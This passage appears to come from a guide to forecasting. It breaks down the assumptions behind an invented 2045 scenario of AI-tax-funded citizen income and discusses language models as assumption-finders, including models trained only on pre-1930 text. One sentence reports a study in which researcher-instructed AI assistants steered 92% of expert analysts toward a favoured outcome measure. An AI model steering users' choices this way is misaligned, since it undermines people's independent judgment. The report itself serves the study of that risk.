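Consider this invented scenario: *In 2045 a tax on AI companies funds a monthly income for every citizen.* Suppose the country has 100 million citizens, AI companies make $6 trillion a year in profit, and the tax rate is 30%. These figures are invented too. If *t* is the tax rate, *P* the yearly profit and *N* the number of citizens, the monthly income is

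*tP*/(12*N*) = (0.3 × $6 trillion)/(12 × 100 million) = $1,500.

The scenario is one sentence long but has at least nine carried-over assumptions or unstated conditions:

| Assumption | Kind | Would the scenario change without it? | Could it fail by 2045? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do enough valuable work to earn large profits | Technical | Yes | Yes |
| The best AI is so expensive to build that few companies compete | Technical | Yes | Yes |
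| Officials can tell AI companies from other companies | Institutional | Yes | Yes |
| The government can tax profits that companies move abroad | Institutional | Yes | Yes |
| AI companies have private owners | Institutional | Slightly, since a state owner could pay citizens directly | Yes |
| Governments still have to respond to voters | Institutional | Yes | Yes |
| The country still exists and has citizens | Institutional | Yes | Unlikely |
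| Money still buys most of what people need | Institutional | Yes | Unlikely |
| Voters accept payments to people who could work but don't | Cultural | Yes | Yes |

The five questions help find some of these assumptions. A reader who notices that a profits tax is only one way to fund an income can find the assumptions about competition and foreign profits. The scenario also changes how people get their income but keeps elections and taxation, which points to the assumption that governments will respond to voters.

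**The first reversal is that many companies can build the best AI.** This is plausible because airlines transformed long-distance travel, yet competition has kept their profit margins thin. If competition cut AI profits to $1 trillion, the same tax would pay each citizen $250 a month. Customers would gain from lower prices, so $250 might buy more than it does now. The government could still provide a monthly income by also taxing land or spending, but a tax on AI companies could not fund most of it.

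**The second reversal is that voters want people to do something in return for the payment.** In 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected an unconditional basic income. But Alaska has paid most of its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, without requiring them to work. The Swiss vote is an uncertain guide to 2045 because it was held when most people who wanted a job could find one. If voters did insist on conditions, the tax could raise the full amount and some citizens would still receive nothing.

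With both reversals as branches, the scenario becomes: *By 2045 AI does much of the work that people were paid to do in 2026, and the government has to decide how to support people without wages. What it does depends on competition between AI companies and on what voters will accept.*

| | Voters accept unconditional payments | Voters want something in return |
|---|---|---|
| **Few AI companies, large profits** | Every citizen gets $1,500 a month from the tax | The tax pays people who study, care for relatives or do public work |
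| **Many AI companies, small profits** | The tax pays $250 a month, and other taxes may add to it | A smaller programme, funded mostly by other taxes, pays people who meet its conditions |

The original scenario, with large profits and unconditional payments, is now one branch of four. If a forecaster gives large profits a 50% chance and unconditional payments a 60% chance, and the two are independent, that branch has a 30% chance. They may not be independent, since voters might be more willing to share the money if a few companies were visibly making enormous profits. To see which branch is becoming more likely, a forecaster could watch AI companies' profit margins and whether new benefit laws require people to work or study.

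### How much to leave fixed

The rewritten scenario still assumes that the country, money and elections will exist. If each of the nine assumptions could hold or fail, there would be 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, versions. That is too many to be useful, and together they would cover so many outcomes that hardly any event could prove the forecaster wrong.

Forecasters have to leave most assumptions in place. They can ignore those that don't affect the conclusion, and state without further analysis those that are unlikely to fail by the forecast's date. That usually leaves a few worth exploring as separate branches of the forecast. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to start with a long list of assumptions and shorten it later. They also suggest leaving less urgent assumptions for the next round of planning, which works well for a forecast updated every year or two.

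Policy Horizons Canada offers another way to choose, by testing each assumption against several scenarios to see whether it fails in all, some, or none of them. An assumption that fails in every plausible scenario should be dropped, while one that fails in only some is a good candidate for a branch.

Questioning an assumption can also produce a wrong forecast, as it did when futurists predicted the end of marriage. Estimating how likely each outcome is matters as much as identifying the possible outcomes.

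### Language models as assumption-finders

A language model can quickly list many assumptions, but it may leave out the important ones. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models to write programs that predict risks from past records. One task was to predict what would happen to a child if social workers did not intervene. The records included children whom social workers had already helped, so a program trained on all the records could rate a child as low-risk because the help had worked. Training on all the records relied on the hidden assumption that past decisions had not affected the outcomes.

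Without a hint, the six older models never corrected for this in the child-welfare task. The five newer models corrected for it in 23% of their responses and mentioned the problem without correcting for it in another 57%. When the instructions specified the aim, the necessary assumption and the method, the models wrote suitable programs 99 to 100% of the time. Writing such a program differs from forecasting, but the result suggests asking a model specific questions, such as the five above, rather than just asking what a forecast assumes.

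People may also rely too much on the model's answers. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which researchers told AI assistants to favour a randomly assigned outcome measure, and 92% of the expert analysts using them chose the one their assistant favoured. Readers can reduce this risk by writing their own list of assumptions before they see the model's.

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models structured analytic techniques to help them form hypotheses from incomplete evidence, and the effects varied from model to model. *GroundWork* (2026) describes software that displays the claims and evidence behind an argument. In a demonstration, an analyst used it to examine the assumptions behind two opposing judgments about whether the United States could end its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. Neither project measured whether forecasts became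 more accurate.

A more basic objection is that models share the assumptions of the texts they learned from. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford point out in *Introducing talkie* (2026) that modern models are closely related because they all learned from the web, directly or through other models. Five models that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

Talkie, their own model, illustrates such a limitation. Its training data was English texts published before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers described a 2026 in which steamships link London and New York in ten days, and treated a second world war as unlikely. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so talkie seems to have carried over conditions from well before 1930. Many of its training texts were older than that.

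Researchers could use such models to study carried-over assumptions on a large scale. They could ask a model trained on text up to 1930 the same questions about work, family, fuel and government thousands of times, then compare its answers with later events. This would provide the fixed questionnaire that scored audits lack. But the answers would reflect the surviving texts, which might not represent what most people of the time believed.

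The models also have technical problems. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations because its training data included some later text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, filtered their texts strictly, but their best version correctly recalled and dated only about 6% of the earlier events they asked about. They mention testing such models on forecasts only as future work.

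Modern models are far better at answering questions about the past. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 and the modern model Kimi K3 scored 94.4. But a modern model's training data also covers what happened next, and telling the model to ignore that doesn't work reliably. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found this by testing nine models on 470 forecasting questions.

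Talking to a model trained on old text may help people notice their own assumptions. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to interact with talkie, which is such a model, or with a modern model. Participants predicted the model's moral judgments on subjects that could include a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. They also rated how much people a century ago valued being good, on a seven-point scale. The talkie group's rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66, and the other group's fell from 5.54 to 5.39. The talkie group also reported reflecting more on their own views. The experiment did not test forecasts, and talkie differs from the modern model in size and style as well as in the date of its training text.

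A model trained only on old text can't identify the assumptions of 2026, but a modern model can help readers find people who reject them, as Charlotte Perkins Gilman rejected the idea that wives belonged at home. Readers can ask the modern model who disputes each important assumption in an AI forecast and why, then read those writers directly.
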